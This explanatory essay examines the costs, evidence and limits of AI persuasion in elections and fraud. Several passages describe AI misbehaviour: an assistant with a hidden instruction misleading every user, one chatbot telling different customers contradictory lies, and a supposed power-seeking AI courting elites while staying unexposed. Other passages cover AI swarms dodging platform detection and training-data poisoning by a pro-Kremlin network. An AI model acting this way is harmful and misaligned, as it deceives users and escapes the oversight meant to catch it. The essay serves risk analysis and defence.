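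Few people responded to the adverts. Of the 8,253 who saw the one that offered a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, an operator who wanted 100,000 such conversations a day would have to show the advert to about 11 million people daily, at a cost of more than $360,000. The operator would have shown it to 130 million American adults in under 12 days. Someone who writes two messages may also leave long before the 14 minutes end.

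The estimate that chatbots are cheaper than adverts depends on unequal assumptions about how much of their effect in a survey would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share for adverts, and the median answer was 14 per cent. They used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They assumed 100 per cent for the chatbot, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

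With the experts' median answer, an extra supporter gained through adverts would cost about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The price of adverts matters too. The $100 figure uses the $50 per thousand views that campaign practitioners reported, but Google's own figures are $2.70 to $8.10, which would bring the cost per supporter down to between $5 and $16 even at 1 per cent. The version published in an academic journal gives almost the same headline range, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

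Newer models have made chatbots more persuasive relative to campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. On the immigration question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the second is an estimate from the team's earlier research because the video failed to play. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok models the least.

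The videos lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so part of the chatbots' lead may come from taking up more of people's time. The second experiment, which tested the newest models, had no human comparison, and the team made no new cost estimate. If the lasting effect had grown from 5 points to 7.5, the cost per supporter would fall from $74 to about $49. More persuasive models therefore reduce that cost much more than cheaper text does, but somebody still has to get people to talk to the chatbots.

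A company that already has an audience avoids most of this expense. The leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, so 100,000 conversations would be less than 0.1% of one day's users. The assumption behind the 6,200 looks much more realistic for such a company. But people open an assistant to ask their own questions, and few want to spend 14 minutes hearing about the pension age. An assistant with a hidden aim would have more opportunities to pursue it when it fits the user's question, such as when someone asks which fund to buy.

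Fraudsters can also afford costs that a political campaign can't. If one conversation in 1,000 ended with a victim losing £40,000, each conversation would bring in £40 on average, far more than the few dollars it cost to start. Losing access to people is more likely to stop a fraudster than cost is. Platforms and messaging services control who can contact their users, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those controls to tighten as AI improves.

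### Learning from every conversation

A canvasser who tries a new opening line has to judge from a few dozen conversations whether it works. An AI can try two openings on thousands of people at once and use the better one with everybody else the same day. A common rule of thumb for how many conversations this takes, if the test is to catch a real difference about four times in five, is:

conversations per version = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

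With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a one-point improvement takes 16 × 25², or 10,000, conversations for each version. A canvasser working every day would need almost two years to test two versions, while an AI holding 100,000 conversations a day would need about five hours.

The operator also has to find out what each conversation achieved. Researchers can ask people for their opinion afterwards, but a fraudster's targets are unlikely to answer a survey. He can see who pays, but few people do. To detect a rise in paying victims from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000, he would need nearly 900,000 conversations. The AI could hold that many in about nine days, but a human working alone could not come close.

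The Levers experiments made models more persuasive by training them on earlier conversations, which is evidence that this kind of learning works. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) say a much faster version may emerge, in which AI agents run millions of small tests on live audiences and share the winning messages with each other. This would require people's reactions to reveal whether they had been persuaded.

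An instruction that makes one model more persuasive may make another less so. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, telling GPT-5 to persuade with information cut its persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while the same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. An operator who copied the best instructions from published research could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive, and would need to run their own tests.

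Analysing old conversations is easier than running experiments, but it can mislead. Chen and colleagues used one model to suggest persuasive strategies by comparing batches of transcripts, and another to rate 4,790 conversations for ten of those strategies. People's views shifted more when the chatbot urged them to do something, such as sign a petition. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree, so the pattern doesn't show that urging people to act persuades them. An adversary would need to assign strategies at random to find out.

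Those in charge of a campaign may not get honest reports of its results. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators of one covert campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. An automated system would be less likely to exaggerate its results to please those in charge, but it could still learn to increase a misleading measure, such as a count of replies that includes people who are only joking.

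### Different stories in private

A television advert shows everyone the same claim, so rivals and journalists can check it. A chatbot could tell a retired teacher that an investment fund holds only government bonds, and tell another customer that the same fund holds fast-growing technology companies. Neither would notice the contradiction unless they discussed what they had been told. A human sales team can do this too, but somebody has to give the staff both scripts, and some of them may object.

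The number of conversations makes such lies harder to hide. If one person in 10,000 posts their conversation online, an AI that holds 100,000 conversations a day will leave about ten public transcripts daily, though someone still has to compare them. In another prediction, Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI agents could give each community its own misleading version of events, tailored to its language and culture.

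### One flaw in every conversation

Suppose 1,000 people each have their own financial adviser, and each adviser has a 1 per cent chance of being crooked. On average, ten people will have a crooked adviser, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero. Now suppose they all use the same AI adviser, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden instruction to mislead them. The average number of people misled is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the AI misleads nobody and a 1 per cent chance that it misleads everybody.

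Any formula that multiplies averages gives the same result whether people are influenced separately or all at once. The difference matters most when the harm depends on many people acting together. A bank can easily cope with 10,000 customers closing their accounts over a year, but it may run out of cash if one assistant frightens all 10,000 into doing so on the same morning.

Someone other than the deployer could also give the system its hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could take control of assistants that people rely on for political information. Two rival campaigns may also rent the same model, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that its maker could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Rival campaigns that hire separate teams of canvassers don't depend on a single supplier in this way.

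Outsiders can try to influence a model through the text it processes. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training language models. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that models occasionally link to websites and posts from foreign influence operations. Planted material can therefore reach people through a chatbot whose deployer means them no harm. These observations don't show how many people saw the material or believed it.

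### Many personas and one operator

One operator can also run many AI personas that pose as unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues call such a group a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. They can work across several platforms with little human oversight.

A swarm could undermine the teacher's defence of asking somebody else. Suppose she asks on her gardening forum whether the fund is sound, and 11 members tell her it is. If each of them is right about investments 60 per cent of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If the fraudster's AI wrote all 11 replies, they are no better evidence than his own word. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to give such agreement too much weight, because people tend to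 adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think.

The personas would have to fit in. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which considers the risk to African democracies, suggests that an operator could combine cues about a persona's identity so that a community takes it for a member. A swarm could also target one person instead of a mass audience. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of personas harassing a journalist or politician with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the target's replies. A single human harasser could not imitate so many personas acting at once.

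Much of the research on swarms uses simulations. In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues ran influence campaigns on an artificial social platform with up to 100,000 agents. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents that only knew who shared their goal coordinated almost as well as agents that discussed their plans and voted on them. An operator might therefore not have to manage each persona closely. But these simulations can't show how real people would respond.

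Some features of a swarm have now appeared in practice. According to American officials and security researchers cited in The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on several social media platforms by themselves and filled them with false posts. Accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans and drew nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. The report describes posts and comments, not long conversations, and following an account doesn't mean being persuaded by it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but questions whether they influence public opinion.

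### Organisations that already reach millions

Human organisations reached mass audiences long before AI. A broadcaster can speak to millions in an evening, and an advertiser can also test different messages and aim them at different groups. Neither can answer an individual's questions, such as what fees an investment fund charges. Scam compounds do answer their targets' questions, but they need many workers to do it.

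Replacing the lone canvasser with an organisation removes most of the AI's advantage in numbers. The AI's lead of 6,200 to one falls to 1.9 to one against 3,333 canvassers holding 30 conversations each, and that remaining lead is the difference in persuasiveness. Using the AI would still save on wages. At £12 an hour, 14 minutes of a canvasser's time costs £2.80, while Chen and colleagues paid about five cents to run a chatbot conversation. But if both sides also spend about $3.60 per conversation on adverts, replacing the canvassers with an AI only roughly halves the total cost.

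Organisations of that size take time to build, however, and are hard to keep secret. If each of 3,333 canvassers has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance that nobody does is less than 4 per cent. With five people running an AI, it is 99.5 per cent. Models also rarely refuse this sort of work. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, they refused to argue for the assigned policy in only one conversation, though the policies were ordinary political positions that a canvasser might have argued for too.

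An organisation can reduce the risk of exposure by deceiving its own staff. The covert operation that tried to claim credit for other people's work had a fake research centre in Latin America. CNA reports that the local employees who interviewed experts and wrote for the centre apparently did not know they were working for Russians. This method has limits because employees can notice what they are doing, and most people would realise that spending months courting lonely pensioners for their savings was dishonest.

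With AI, a handful of people can therefore run two-way conversations on the scale of a broadcast, which neither a broadcaster nor a scam compound can do. A state that can already pay and silence thousands of workers mostly gains lower costs and faster changes of plan. AI matters much more to a small group, which could never have hired or controlled that many workers.

### Detection and shutdown

Central control also makes an AI system easier to stop. A supplier that cuts off one chatbot can end all its conversations at once, whereas police who arrest one canvasser leave 3,332 at work. Suppliers can also see what operators would prefer to hide. In August 2026, OpenAI shut down a group of accounts from Russia whose operators had asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian speakers (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*).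 The operators of the fake research centre had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports, which helped OpenAI work out what they were doing.

No supplier can cut off an open-weight model running on the operator's own computers. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns used Chinese models of this kind, and The Indian Express reports that in most of the cases it describes, the operators had turned off the safeguards. Stopping such campaigns falls to the platforms where the agents appear.

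Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence. A swarm can avoid this by varying its wording and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues don't expect detection to stop every swarm. They say its purpose is to make swarms more expensive and more likely to be caught. They recommend continuous monitoring with outside audits, because platforms may be reluctant to remove fake accounts that make their services look busier. They also acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to tell from real grassroots campaigns, which often come in sudden bursts.

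A platform has even less to compare when conversations are private, because each victim sees only her own. But if a thousand customers of different ages and from different towns suddenly start sending their savings to the same unknown fund, their banks may notice a pattern that none of the customers could see.

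## The case that the effects are small, and the replies

Sceptics argue that persuasion of any kind barely works, that few people will give an AI their attention, that the effects of AI persuasion don't show up outside experiments, and that rival persuaders cancel each other out. Their case is strong for elections, the subject of most of the research, but much weaker for fraud and other private manipulation, where there is no vote count to reveal an effect and usually nobody argues for the other side.

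### Whether persuasion barely works

Some of the best evidence that advertising has little effect comes from the American presidential election of 2016. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran experiments in 29 weeks between March and election day. Each time, they randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch real campaign adverts or an advert for car insurance, then asked for their views. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 people, the campaign adverts moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

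A small average can hide large effects on particular groups, so Coppock and colleagues looked for them. The adverts had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in both closely contested and safe states. Attacking a candidate worked no better than promoting one. Chance could explain the variation in results between adverts.

Canvassers have done no better than adverts, even though a person at the door is harder to ignore. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of real American campaigns with nine of their own. From the earlier studies, they estimated that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Nearly all of their own studies found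 no effect on election day, and lack of exposure can't explain this because canvassers spoke to voters face to face.

Kalla and Broockman attribute this to voters having heard the arguments from all sides by the last weeks of a campaign, and to most of them voting based on the candidate's party. Persuasion works better when those conditions are absent. On ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the options, campaign contact moved votes by about 3.2 points. Contact long before a general election often seemed to work when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the studies that measured it again later.

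Campaigns can also do better by identifying persuadable voters. Working America, the canvassing organisation that took part in Kalla and Broockman's studies, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see who could be persuaded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition.

AI conversations have since had larger effects than adverts. Before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the other person's views, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The 2,306 American participants first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. A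 chatbot that agreed with them strengthened their preference slightly, and one that disagreed had a larger effect.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior author of the study, gave the share of people who changed how they said they would vote in an AFP report carried by Vanguard.

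| Kind of contact | When researchers measured it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential adverts, 2016 | Straight afterwards | 0.7 points on voting intention, possibly zero |
| Campaign contact in the last two months of a general election | Around election day | About 1 voter in 800 |
| AI conversation, United States | Straight afterwards | 3.9 points; about 1 person in 25 switched |
| AI conversation, Canada and Poland | Straight afterwards | Up to 10 points; about 1 person in 10 switched |

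The gap between one in 800 and one in 25 exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the one in 25 comes from a question asked just after the conversation. In the United States, only a third of the effect remained after a month. That would leave about 1.3 points, close to what an advert achieves when measured immediately. Rand also acknowledges that voting intentions are not votes. A fairer comparison would randomly assign voters in a real campaign to talk to an AI or a canvasser, and measure both groups around election day.

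Still, the experiments by Lin and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters have already taken in all the information they want. People moved towards the other side after hearing its case for six minutes. Perhaps they had never given that case so much attention before, and listened this time only because the researchers were paying them.

Even if political persuasion is as weak as Kalla and Broockman think, the same may not be true of fraud. The retired teacher can't judge an investment fund by its party label or draw on weeks of public debate about it. Their explanation for the weak effects in politics therefore gives a reason to expect her to be easier to persuade about the fund than about a president.

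### Whether anyone will listen

Simon argues that producing persuasive content is easy, but getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), he, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the related argument that people can already find as much misinformation as they want, so producing more of it won't necessarily make them consume more.

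Early uses of AI by political campaigns support him. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes how Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI telephone service in 2024. The service made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that called itself an AI volunteer.

Text messages did somewhat better in the 2026 midterm elections. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a human almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. About 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which is between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 voters who receive a message.

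Other figures are lower. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political runs such chatbots for Democrats, told CBS News that the firm had sent more than 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). That is about one conversation for every 86 texts, though some voters probably received several texts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. The firms that sell these services have an incentive to report high response rates, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

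But a manipulator doesn't need to win people's attention when they already give it to an assistant or a companion app. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. When the hospital offers her extra shifts at a reduced rate, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. No one had to advertise to her or hold her attention, and the chatbot already has information about why she might accept.

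Outsiders can also try to reach people through assistants those people already use. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares this to search engine optimisation, in which companies adjust their websites to rank higher in search results. Companies now have a reason to write for AI models too, so that assistants will mention them. A fund's seller could use this method to get the fund recommended to the teacher without contacting her.

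Deployers without an audience are held back mainly by the difficulty of getting people's attention, and once they have an audience, the main restraint is the risk to their reputation. The most worrying deployers are those that neither restraint holds back, such as a companion app whose users don't resent being kept talking, or a fraudster who can make a living from a few replies from lonely people.

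### Whether effects would be visible outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, we should be able to see its effects, but we can't. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, so a late swing towards them would have suggested that the adverts worked. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have also performed badly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

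Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion too easy because participants have volunteered their attention, trust the source by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, may have the door slammed on them. The suggestion about weakly held views fits poorly with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots had larger effects on people who began by supporting the other candidate. Tadepalli's point about attention is much stronger.

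However, the election results are a poor test of AI conversation. Most of the Republican money went on adverts, which can't answer questions. Vector Political, which did some of the texting, worked for Democrats, who did better than the polls predicted. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and both parties used AI, so we can't infer from the polling error whether the texts worked or which party benefited from using AI.

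There were also too few conversations to affect a national result. Suppose that all 35,000 of Vector's conversations were as persuasive as those in the American experiment, and that one in 25 switched a vote:

35,000 ÷ 25 = 1,400 votes

Those votes would be spread across all of the firm's clients. If a hundred firms had each switched as many, the total would be 140,000 votes, or about 0.14 per cent of 100 million. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the parties would change by 0.28 points. A polling error of four points would hide that. The missing swing is therefore good evidence that AI conversations have not reached many voters, but weak evidence of how persuasive they are when they do.

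Evidence about private manipulation would be even harder to find because, as Daily Maverick points out, only the user sees what a chatbot tells them. How much the lack of visible effects should reassure us depends on how likely they would have been to show up:

odds after seeing nothing = odds before × chance of seeing nothing if the effect is real ÷ chance of seeing nothing if it is not

Suppose someone starts out thinking a large effect is as likely to be real as not, and that nothing would show up if it were not. If a large effect on elections would be visible 90 per cent of the time, seeing nothing lowers its probability from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a large effect on private fraud would be visible only 20 per cent of the time, seeing nothing lowers its probability only to about 44 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why seeing no effect should reassure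 us more about election propaganda than about private fraud.

Someone may still have a record of a private conversation. CBS News reports that campaigns can receive full transcripts of their chatbots' conversations with voters. Suppliers of commercial models can often see these conversations too, but their reports cover only the operations they catch, which may be the clumsier ones.

Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, but there is more evidence of AI being used in fraud. The scam gangs use ChatGPT daily, which shows that criminals find it useful, but not that victims lose more money because of it.

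Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. But he suspects that experiments understate what the models can do. In an OpenAI test, raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies on r/ChangeMyView. When the Zurich researchers secretly used AI on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Zurich researchers' AI posted the best of 16 drafts and sometimes used invented identities, but a real manipulator could do both.

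### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

In politics, every side can use the same models, so their efforts might cancel out. Kalla and Broockman's evidence suggests that cancellation is not why past campaigns had little effect, although it is often given as the reason. The experiments they collected assigned contact at random, and a rival campaign would not have known whom to contact in response. If canvassing had worked, the people who received it would have shifted relative to those who did not. Competing arguments may still matter because voters who have heard both sides are harder to persuade.

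The effects of two AIs could also cancel out on average but not for each individual. Suppose two campaigns use equally persuasive AIs, and each AI talks to 50,000 voters chosen independently at random from an electorate of a million. About 2,500 people will talk to both AIs, and about 95,000 will talk to only one. If both AIs lie, all of those 95,000 will have been misled, even though the average opinion has not changed.

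Campaigns rarely have equal resources either. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that it is hard to predict which adverts will persuade people, and that experiments help identify them. The benefit goes mainly to well-funded campaigns, which can afford to show the best adverts to large audiences. A campaign with more money or a better model could gain similarly by testing its chatbots.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* casts further doubt on using AI systems to check one another. It argues that two AIs arguing against each other would help people only as much as AI debate does in general, which is uncertain, and that an honest AI may be unable to catch another's lies. People also have a poor record of abandoning false beliefs shared by people they trust. An AI could exploit this by reaching someone's friends and filling that person's social media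 feed.

A fraudster usually faces no opposing campaign. Nobody profits from advertising to the retired teacher that she should leave her £40,000 where it is. A seller of another fund might compete for her money but would also want her to move it. Her bank may warn her about the transfer and her son may object, but the fraudster can choose when to approach her and tell her to keep the transfer secret.

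### Whether small effects are enough

An effect that is small on average can still decide something important. Coppock himself says in Yale University's *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the effects of adverts could decide a close election.

Suppose a million people vote and one side wins by 2,000 votes. Changing the result would require slightly more than 1,000 voters to switch sides. That would take about 25,000 conversations at the rate in the American AI experiment, and about 800,000 at the rate Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaign contact.

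The campaign still has to find 25,000 people willing to talk. If 1.7 per cent of those it texts reply, it would have to text about 1.5 million people, more than the number who vote. If 10 per cent reply, it would have to text 250,000, which is possible. But if the conversations took place a month before the election and only a third of the switches lasted, it would need three times as many conversations and texts. An AI could therefore decide a very close contest under favourable conditions, though the campaign would have to guess which contests would be that close.

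Small effects matter in a close contest whether the persuader is a human or an AI. Twenty-eight canvassers, each holding 30 conversations a day, could hold about 25,000 in a month. If they were half as persuasive as the AI, 56 canvassers would have the same effect as the AI would in 25,000 conversations. A close contest therefore does not by itself make an AI more dangerous than a well-staffed campaign.

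The case for small averages is stronger when a few people are highly vulnerable. If a fraudster's chatbot ruins one person in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, an experiment with 1,000 participants has about a 90 per cent chance of including nobody it could ruin:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

If a chatbot ruined about one in every 10,000 people it spoke to, researchers testing it would probably conclude that it was harmless. Yet it would ruin about ten people if it spoke to 100,000. Coppock and colleagues found that adverts affect everyone about equally, but this does not rule out such rare harm. They compared the averages of large groups, such as Democrats and independents, which would not reveal a few unusually vulnerable individuals.

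Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI that wanted influence over a country could try to win over a few people who have power or might gain it, and then support those who made progress. It would not have to persuade the whole population. Political and religious leaders have attracted devoted followers with ordinary human skills, so an AI only slightly better than the best of them might be enough. Some people have already formed intense attachments to chatbots, and a few have acted on delusions that a chatbot encouraged.

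Critics answer that those leaders also depended on war, crisis and luck. People notice unusual bids for power and resist them, so a trick that works once may not work again. The disagreement is partly about how often an attempt would succeed compared with how often it would be exposed. If each attempt has a chance *s* of success and a chance *e* of an exposure that ends the whole campaign, and the AI keeps trying until one or the other happens, then:

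chance of succeeding before exposure = *s* ÷ (*s* + *e*)

An AI that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and is exposed once in 100 has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before it is exposed. If secrecy reduced exposure to once in 10,000 attempts, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. Experiments on opinions about the pension age don't estimate either rate for people in power, so the argument shows that an AI could succeed this way, but not how likely it is to do so.

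### How developers treat the risk

Two leading developers made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025. In 2023, OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track. Tadepalli recalls that two months before the framework was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

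OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories when it revised the framework in April 2025. It reserved those categories for risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm also had to be measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions across society. It left persuasion to its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

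Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Reaching a critical level triggers a review of the company's safety measures before it releases the model. DeepMind presented the new level as exploratory and said it built on the company's research into how AI manipulates people.

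The two companies disagree more about what a framework for severe risks should cover than about the evidence. If persuasion harms people gradually and corrections can repair the damage, OpenAI's criteria give it a reason to handle the problem outside its framework. DeepMind's approach makes more sense if a sufficiently manipulative model could do severe damage before anyone noticed, because the company would want to measure that ability before release.

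The teacher's case could fall outside either framework. Losing £40,000 would be a catastrophe for her, but it would take about five million such losses to reach £200 billion. Whether her chatbot refused to promote the fund would depend on the ordinary rules against fraud and how well the company enforced them.
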